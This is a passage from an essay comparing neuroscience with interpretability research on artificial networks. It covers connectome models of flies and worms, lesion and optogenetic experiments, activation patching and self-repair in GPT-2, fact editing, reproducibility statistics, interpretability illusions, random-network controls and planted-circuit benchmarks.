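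strength = sign × number of synapses × factor for that pair of cell types

The signs came from studies of which signalling chemicals and receptors the cells use. The factors were unknown, as were each cell type's response speed and resting voltage. This left 734 unknown numbers, whereas a model without the wiring diagram would have had well over a million. Lappalainen and colleagues found values for them by training the model, like any artificial network, to judge motion in video clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

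The researchers trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with 26 published experiments. Experimenters had established whether 32 cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening, and the typical prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two families of cells best known for detecting motion, T4 and T5. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still got brightening and darkening right but predicted the direction of motion badly. Trained models that included the connections between cell types but not those between individual cells also did badly.

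The lobster problem also appeared here, in a milder form. The 50 trained models fell into three groups according to how a cell type called T4c behaved. In one group the cells responded to upward motion, as they do in real flies; in another they responded to downward motion; and in the third they had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the video task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. The correct group had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent below that of the downward-motion group. One recording from a real T4c cell would be enough to identify the correct group, and would also show how two of the cell types that feed into T4c behave.

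Lappalainen and colleagues also measured how much knowing the strengths of connections improves predictions. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, treated them as unknown brains, and tried to predict the activity of their units from the wiring and the task. When each network had only 10% of the possible connections, predicted and true activity had a correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, it fell to 0.38. Adding even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9, however dense the wiring was.

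This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can be used to explain what individual neurons do. The case is favourable because the motion circuit repeats the same pattern of cells hundreds of times across the eye and biologists already knew its task. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that change how neurons respond. For much of the fly's brain, nobody yet knows what task to train a model on.

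### Worm and fly simulations in 2025 and 2026

Simulating the whole animal is a stricter test of what researchers know. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes that a successful simulation of the worm should respond to a poke or a light as a real worm would, and keep behaving like one without building up errors over time.

No simulation meets this standard. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, models the worm from its ion channels to its muscles and can produce basic crawling. Biologists have measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project borrows values from other species. Signals in the model also pass only from neurons to body, not back, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, connects brain, body and surroundings in a loop and reproduces the worm's zigzag path. Another 2024 project dropped biological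 detail and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they have no body or senses. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only a core set of neurons that control movement. Its developers stimulated these neurons one at a time, as Randi and colleagues had done in living worms, and found that the simulated circuit has a built-in bias towards crawling forwards.

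The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that a whole-worm model is still out of reach because the existing datasets are too small and the wiring, gene activity and recordings come from different worms. It proposes recording from and stimulating every neuron in a worm, then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animal, and repeating this for many worms.

Models of the whole fly brain have correctly predicted how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In early March 2026 the startup Eon Systems made a much larger claim, that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, which then performed several behaviours. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that the company had combined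 existing models of the fly's brain and body, and that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

The question about the nerve cord matters because much of the control of movement may happen outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of how the fly's whole nervous system connects with its body. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a true brain emulation would need the wiring, hormones and some cells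 other than neurons, accurate activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these.

### What a connectome leaves out

As the worm, the lobster and the fly illustrate, a connectome omits the exact strengths of the connections, the chemical signals that bypass them, and the way each cell responds to its inputs. The architecture and weights of a trained artificial network, by contrast, include everything that affects its output. The code contains the rule each unit follows, the strength of every connection is a stored number, and signals can reach a unit only through operations the programmers wrote. If a model picks its words partly at random, the code specifies that too.

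The worm is therefore not a case of full access, so the failure to understand it is much weaker evidence against the access explanation than a full-access failure would be. In the earlier example, the probability of the access explanation fell from 0.32 to 0.05 when a full-access system stayed obscure. That assumed only a 0.1 chance of such a failure if access were the real obstacle. With so much of the worm unobserved, failure is likely under the access explanation too. If its chance is 0.7 rather than 0.1, and the chances under the methods and complexity explanations stay at 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the access explanation falls only to 0.28.

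The details further support this. Randi and colleagues measured some of what the map had left out, and their predictions improved. Lappalainen and colleagues could see everything in their trained model, and they were able to trace how its T4 cells detect motion. Each cell receives fast excitation from one place and slower inhibition from a neighbouring one, so motion in one direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. Experiments on real flies had already found the same mechanism, so Lappalainen and colleagues knew what to look for, which limits what their success proves.

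This defence is risky because people can blame almost any failure on missing data. The access explanation is supported only if neuroscientists keep explaining more as their measurements improve. So far, better measurements of the worm have improved predictions of its neural activity, but they have not yet led to a general account of how it decides what to do. If neuroscientists complete the measurements that The Transmitter's essay proposes and still can't explain the worm, the access explanation will be hard to defend.

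### A trillion weights, and who can read them

A person can look up any number in a neural network, but could not read every number in a very large one. A hypothetical language model with a trillion weights would have about 18,000 times as many weights as the fly map has synapses. A person reading one weight a second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to read them all.

The activations are more numerous still. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each produces 100,000 activations for every piece of a word it processes:

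100 × 100,000 = 10 million activations per piece

A text of 1,000 pieces, about 750 English words, produces 10 billion activations, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the training text had 10 trillion pieces, a complete record of the model's activations on it would take up 200 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire mouse brain, detailed enough to trace its wiring, would take up about one exabyte.

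Even that record would cover a tiny part of what the model could do. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰ possible inputs that are ten pieces long. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to check. Researchers can observe the network on any input they choose, but they may not choose one that triggers a dangerous behaviour.

Computers can read networks too large for people to read, so size alone doesn't make a network impossible to understand. But researchers must then rely on summaries, and someone has to decide what to summarise, including which units or combinations of units are meaningful. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* claims only that researchers have "in principle" everything they need to reason through a network.

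Many researchers don't even have complete observation of the leading closed models. The weights are secret, so only the company's staff and anyone it lets in can observe these models fully.

| | Company staff | Outsider, open-weight model | Outsider, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learning rule | Yes | Often in outline | Rarely in detail |
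| Training data | Yes | Rarely | No |

In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, the neuroscientist who heard Olah's 2026 keynote agrees that language models are easier to study than brains, because "you have access to all weights". Olah has that access to Anthropic's Claude models, but almost no one in his audience does. Outsiders can send Claude a question and read the answer, but they can't record its activations, whereas a worm biologist can watch about 150 neurons at once.

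## Whether exact intervention reveals what a part does

Recordings can show that a part is active during a behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on it. To test that, researchers change the part and see whether the behaviour changes. Neuroscientists do this with tools that also disturb the surrounding tissue, whereas anyone with a network's weights can change one number and nothing else. If neuroscience is slow largely because its tools are imprecise, these experiments should be much easier to interpret in networks.

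### Interventions in animals

The oldest tool is the lesion. A surgeon can suck out a piece of brain tissue, but this also cuts nerve fibres that pass through it. Injecting a toxin can kill the neurons and spare the fibres, though it is hard to tell how far the toxin has spread. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes how surgical removal misled researchers. Monkeys became much worse at recognising objects after surgeons removed the amygdala and hippocampus, so researchers concluded that recognition memory depended on those two structures. But the surgeons had damaged nearby cortex to reach them. When researchers later used a toxin that spared this cortex and the passing fibres, monkeys had no such deficit.

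The effects of drugs are reversible. Muscimol, which strengthens inhibition, takes 10 to 20 minutes to silence a region and wears off after a few hours, but how far it spreads is also hard to measure.

Optogenetics lets researchers switch neurons on or off within milliseconds by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then shining light on them. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that in mice, blue light fell to half its strength within 0.14 millimetres to the side, but the silencing spread about a millimetre because the silenced neurons stopped exciting their neighbours. When the light went off, the neurons fired more than usual.

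Light has other side effects. According to the review *Optophysiology*, common doses warm the tissue by 0.2 to 2°C, and light alone has suppressed firing in neurons without the light-sensitive protein. *Light Up the Brain* adds that silencing a neuron for a long time with one type of this protein can upset its chloride balance, so that it then fires in response to incoming signals.

### Interventions in artificial networks

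Interpretability researchers have four main tools.

| Tool | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces a part's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on an unrelated input |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run of the network into another |
| Steering | Adds a chosen pattern to the activations, such as one that stands for a topic |
| Weight editing | Changes stored weights, which affects every later run |

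*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known early use of patching. It studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. The model has to supply the next word of a sentence about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Researchers still use this test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

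GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are parts that copy information from earlier words to later ones. To find out which heads matter, researchers can patch them one at a time:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and subtract its score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The average gap over many such sentences was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.
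2. Run the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Save the output of one head. It still reflects the grammar but contains nothing about Mary or John.
3. Run the original sentence again, replacing that head's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how much the gap shrinks, then repeat for the other heads.

Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, in which the replaced output travels only along chosen routes. They first let it reach the model's final output without passing through any other head. Three heads stood out, each of which attends from the end of the sentence to the names and copies one of them, so they called these heads name movers. Two other heads instead lowered the score of the right name. They then patched the routes into the name movers and found four heads that turn the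 name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and they continued backwards from there.

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the remaining one. When every head outside the circuit was ablated, the model kept 87% of the original gap.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". They acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. But the prediction came from a claim about what the heads do, so its success is stronger evidence than a list of heads that matter.

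### A network with two units

A much smaller network shows why a list of parts that matter isn't enough. It has two inputs, x and y, and two units:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

When the inputs are 0 or 1, the output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| x, y | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with h2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
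| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Removing h2 spoils only the last case, which is the only one where h2 is active. h2 corrects h1's sum when the total goes above 1. It responds to the total, not to whether both inputs are on, so it is also 1 when x is 2 and y is 0. Calling it the "(1,1) unit" would therefore be a mistake, like one a neuroscientist might have made by announcing Donkey Kong transistors in the microprocessor.

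Patching shows more about how h2 does this. If we copy h2's value from the (1,1) run into the (0,1) run, the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1. If h2 switched the answer to 0, the output would have been 0, so h2 must be subtracting a fixed amount.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often confuse. A part has causal relevance if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Organisation is how the roles of different parts depend on one another. Ablating h2 establishes its causal relevance, but to establish its role, researchers need to state what they think it does and find a test for which rival accounts predict different results, such as the input (2,0).

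Organisation needs a further test. Suppose another network calculates h2 from h1 instead of from the inputs:

h2 = max(0, h1 − 1)

This network has the same activations and the same output as the first on every possible input, so researchers could not distinguish the two by recording their activity, but they could by intervening. On the input (1,1), setting h1 to zero makes the first network output −2, because h2 is still 1. In the second network, h2 also falls to zero, and the output is 0. With two units, we could read this difference from the wiring, but a large network's wiring allows so many routes that researchers have to test which ones matter.

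### A song that comes back and a plan held twice

Hu and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with examples from animals as well as networks. One concerns the zebra finch, whose males learn a courtship song. A brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which is thought to control the song's timing. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues silenced Nif in five adult finches with the drug muscimol. Their songs broke down into something like the babbling of young birds. Injections just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

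When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif permanently, the birds resumed singing two days later with songs much as before, although the evidence above suggests that Nif produces part of the song. The birds hadn't sung in between, so they had not relearned the song through practice.

Recordings from HVC explained the difference. A lesion to Nif badly disturbed HVC's activity on the same side at first, but the activity returned to its usual pattern over the next few days. HVC had depended on Nif's input to keep working and then adjusted to losing it. Otchy and colleagues call a part permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies such information. Nif appears to be permissive for the adult song, but it may be instructive in young birds, which need it to learn a song by imitation.

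The team found the same pattern in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart. One rat did badly when muscimol silenced its motor cortex, but performed normally ten days after a lesion there.

The other animal case concerns how the two sides of a mouse's premotor cortex are organised. Before a planned movement, neurons on both sides show activity that predicts which movement the mouse will make. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side with light. That side's activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but it did not when they silenced both sides. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and found that each side could maintain the activity alone.

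Each side can therefore hold the plan, and an undisturbed side can restore the other. Silencing one side alone would have suggested that it hardly mattered. Without similar contrasting experiments, the explanation often remains uncertain. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two motor areas together impaired mice more than silencing either alone. This could be because the two areas do the same job, or because other areas make up for the loss of one.

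### Self-repair in language models

Language models also compensate for lost parts. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name, and Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this effect in several families of models and on ordinary text. They compared how much a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word with how much the score changes when they ablate the head:

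self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, and ablating a head sometimes raised the score.

Some of this repair involves no backup parts. Before producing its scores, a model rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. In the example above, if the correct word's score was 15, enlarging everything by 2% would add about 0.3, enough to account for all the repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling explains up to 30% of self-repair on average.

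Another part of self-repair comes from later units that normally cancel some of a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later unit subtracts 0.7 in response. If researchers remove the head, the unit has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the circuit for Mary and John, the two heads that lower the right name's score behave this way, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the circuit's self-repair to them.

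The finch's HVC took days to recover and presumably changed in the process, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, with its weights unchanged, because the later parts receive different inputs. In both cases, though, the result combined what the part does with how the rest of the system reacted. Silencing Nif made it look more important to the song than it was, while ablating the name movers made them look less important than they were.

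Rushing and Nanda think that researchers can often still find circuits despite this partial repair. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out. Researchers are more likely to misclassify borderline heads.

### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, one would expect them to know where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

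The researchers located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. The more that returns, the more information about the fact those layers carry.

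Next they used a weight-editing method called ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They edited one layer at a time and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer.

The tracing results were almost unrelated to how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

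Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success, even when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. This suggests that the weak relationship isn't only due to ROME's average score of 99% at layer 6, which leaves little variation to explain. Their evidence is limited to simple facts and to models no larger than GPT-J.

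They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. An edit to one layer can then override what the others contribute. Causal tracing measures where the model carries the information during a run, whereas editing tests where a change will alter the answer. Accurate tracing can therefore still be a poor guide to editing. A successful edit is also weak evidence that a researcher has found where a fact is stored, although many studies have used edits to confirm such findings.

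### Which problems exactness removes

| Problem | Example in animals | In a network with full access |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention damages other parts | Surgery cuts passing fibres | Removed |
| Nobody knows exactly what it reached | A drug spreads through tissue | Removed |
| The system adapts before the test | The finch recovers within days | Removed, because the weights stay fixed |
| Other parts react to the change | HVC falters without Nif | Remains, but researchers can measure or block it |
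| Several parts can do the same job | Each side of the mouse's premotor cortex can hold the plan | Remains |
| One result fits several roles | Silencing Nif suggests that it produces the song | Remains |

Being able to stop other parts from reacting to a change is a large advantage. In path patching, researchers change one head while holding the others at their normal values. The equivalent in the finch would be to silence Nif while keeping HVC's activity normal. The song would presumably continue. Otchy and colleagues instead had to record from HVC for days after making lesions.

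But exact interventions can put a network into states that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Researchers also have to choose what to put in place of the part they remove, and equally exact choices can suggest different things about that part. In the two-unit network, setting h2 to zero makes one of the four outputs wrong. Setting it to its average, 0.25, changes the outputs to −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all of which are wrong.

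What an intervention reveals also depends on the choice of part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that single attention heads, like single neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so removing one head may disturb several functions.

The problems in the first half of the table support the access explanation, because better tools would remove them from neuroscience as well. The problems in the second half fit the methods explanation better, since researchers need hypotheses and well-chosen tests to solve them. Being able to run experiments quickly on networks helps with these too.

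Speed helps less when parts can replace one another, because researchers then have to remove them in combination. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models cope with corrupted text, disables random sets of four or six of the eight attention heads in a layer, as well as all eight. A computer can easily test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets.

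Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they checked whether their circuit was complete. If it was, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have affected both alike. It did when they chose heads at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, some made the two differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious meaning, so the researchers could tell that their explanation was missing something, but not what.

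## Unlimited copies, and networks whose workings are known in advance

Anyone can check what Wang and colleagues reported about GPT-2 small by downloading the same model, removing the same attention heads and comparing the numbers. Neuroscientists can't do this with an animal. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that they soon lose access even to a neuron they found themselves, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change. Olah's collaborators all know unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 as a car detector, and they can return to it at any time.

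Researchers can also build a network to a known design and check whether their methods recover it, much as Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip whose design was known. Such tests should expose methods that don't work, and copying networks should make findings more reliable.

### Rerunning, retraining and cross-checking

People use the word "replication" for three different things.

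| | What changes | What success shows | With animals | With artificial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Nothing | The experiment gives the reported result | Impossible, except for the analysis of saved data | Easy for anyone with the weights |
| Retraining | The random starting weights | The finding holds for other networks made the same way | The nearest equivalent is testing another animal | Cheap for small networks, very expensive for the largest |
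| Cross-checking | The data or the method | The finding doesn't depend on one choice of either | Possible | Possible |

Unlimited copies of a network make it easy to rerun experiments, but because the copies are identical, they can't show whether another training run would have produced a different mechanism. A neuroscientist who tests ten mice has ten different brains and learns something about mice in general, while someone who puts ten million sentences through one language model learns only about that model. Learning about more than that model requires retraining, and a company that has paid to train its largest model has little reason to pay again just to find out.

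This matters a great deal for claims about how language models work in general, but less for judging whether one particular model is safe.

### Low power and 70 analyses of one dataset

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues estimated the power of neuroscience studies from 49 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found a median of 21%. *Power-up* (Nord, Valton and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed all 730 studies individually and got 23%.

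Low power makes positive findings less trustworthy as well as rarer. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 200 are real, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each of the other 800. With 21% power, they detect 42 real effects and get 40 false alarms, so about half of their positive findings are true. With 80% power, they detect 160 real effects and get the same 40 false alarms, so four fifths of their positive findings are true. Small studies also overestimate the effects they detect, because a weak effect passes the test only when chance inflates its measured size.

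Statistical power varies by type of study. Nord and colleagues found a median power of 11% in studies of links with particular genes, 20% in treatment trials, 32% in brain imaging, 47% in neurochemistry and 50% in psychology. Button's team had a much lower figure for neuroimaging, 8%, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*. Nord and colleagues conclude that many studies are badly underpowered but many others are adequate.

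Neuroscientists use small samples largely because animals, patients and scanner time are expensive. An interpretability researcher can run more inputs through a network until chance has little effect on the results. So part of neuroscience's slow progress does come from limited access to data, a problem that researchers studying artificial networks don't have.

But researchers can have plenty of data and still disagree about what it means. In a 2020 study, *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans. The scans came from 108 people making decisions about risk (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a certain brain region was related to a certain feature of the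 task. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

According to figures in Hanson (2022), *The Failure of Blobology*, 84% of the teams answered yes to one question, 6% to each of three others, and between 22% and 37% to each of the remaining five. On the question where 37% answered yes, two teams chosen at random would disagree almost half the time.

Hanson objects that agreement looks much better, at about 80%, if measured as the share of teams that sided with the majority on each question. But the teams answered no about 72% of the time overall, so teams that ignored the scans and answered no at that rate would have reached about 72% agreement.

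A better defence is that yes-or-no answers hide similarities. Teams with very similar maps of brain activity sometimes gave opposite answers, and when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found a clear consensus about which regions were active. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) blame the custom of hiding every result below a cutoff, which makes a region just under it look completely inactive. Agreement was also fairly high in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a later study of another imaging method, where at least 80% of 38 analyses agreed on five of seven questions about groups of people.

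All 70 teams had exact copies of the same data, so their results differed only because they analysed it differently. Interpretability researchers who share a network are in the same position. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such autoencoders on identical data from one language model, changing only the random starting weights. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched across training runs.

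### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

Researchers often interpret a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the most activating ones began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and cases. All three tests used the same network, and anyone who repeated just one of them would have gotten the same misleading result.

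To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated the neuron most. They did so in only 14% of random sets, so the patterns weren't just imagined. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons had patterns in 82% of sets, about the same share as single neurons.

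The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region. The few sentences farthest along almost any direction will therefore probably belong to one cluster and share a topic. That topic shows which cluster lies at the edge of the dataset in that direction, which may have little to do with what the neuron does.

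Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Full access to a network makes this kind of cross-checking easy, but researchers still have to think of doing it.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The dead salmon study mentioned earlier shows how a method can find something where nothing exists. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, divided the search area into 8,064 voxels (small volumes) and tested each with a one in a thousand risk of a false alarm, which would produce about eight false alarms on average. Sixteen voxels appeared active, including a cluster in the brain cavity. None remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

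The correction was already available in all the major software packages, but many scientists didn't use it. The later journal version, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, found that between 60% and 75% of the relevant 2008 articles in five journals had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had.

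*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to artificial networks, replacing the fish with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. In one demonstration, a randomised BERT processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe predicted their sentiment from its activations with partial success. Even with random weights, a network passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment.

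A probe can find information even in a randomised network. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this, because the information really is there. The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on a randomised copy. For example, if a probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network, 72% on the random one and 50% by guessing, then training accounts for at most 8 of the 30 points by which it beats guessing. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a half-trained version to test narrower claims. Neuroscientists have no equivalent control, since they can't randomise a person's synapses and repeat the scan.

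*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features from trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well a model could use it to recognise which words activated the feature. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped.

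Features from random networks tended to respond to a single word in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. So the autoencoders did find signs of learning, but the usual score didn't reflect them. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of networks trained on chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because words are already rare, meaningful pieces before any network processes them.

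### Many explanations of one small network

Even a trained network that does its task perfectly can have too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs and two layers of three units to output 1 if exactly one input is 1, the same task as the two-unit network in the previous section. Their network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

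They first looked for circuits that still gave the right answers after the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit allowed 535.8 sets of labels on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They also tried the reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swapping activations had the effects expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

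A unit can have several labels because its activations are numbers, and someone must decide which numbers count as "on". In the two-unit network, h1 takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four pairs of inputs. It is an OR gate if anything above 0.5 counts as on, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. The AND label fails here because the units' labels would no longer account for the network's output. In a network with more units, more combinations of labels can account for the output.

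The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Some of these explanations may not be rivals. If a network does the same calculation in two places, both circuits exist, just as both sides of the mouse's premotor cortex can hold a plan. Méloux and colleagues also mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different quantities but make identical predictions. Anyone who only wants to predict and control a network may not mind having thousands of adequate explanations.

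Having several explanations is a problem when they agree on the inputs tested but disagree on others. Running a circuit on its own shows that it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the whole network relies on it. Stricter tests, such as the interventions that separated the two versions of h2 in the previous section, would eliminate many of the 45,500. Nobody knows how many would remain in a large language model, which is very different from these toy networks. But the result shows that passing one popular test doesn't establish that an explanation is the right one.

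### Networks built to a known design

The most direct way to test an interpretability method is to apply it to a network that someone has built to work in a known way. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into the weights of a transformer. One such program takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a c x" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network first marks each letter as 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks up to that point. Researchers know exactly which parts do this, so they can check whether a method finds them.

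Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity in the program has its own place in the activations. InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is more realistic. They trained a network by repeatedly copying activations from one input's run into another's and adjusting the weights until the output changed as it would in the planted program. They also trained the parts outside the planted circuit to have no effect. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known. ACDC did best among the circuit-finding methods they compared. It tests connections one by one and is slower than several of the others.

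In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted features instead of circuits. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

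| Type of autoencoder | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, some much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second test, all four autoencoders reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of their variation. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, an autoencoder can usually find a combination of wrong features that adds up to nearly the right total. Someone who checked only how well the autoencoders reproduced the activations would have missed the failure. The first task was possible, since TopK solved it almost perfectly.

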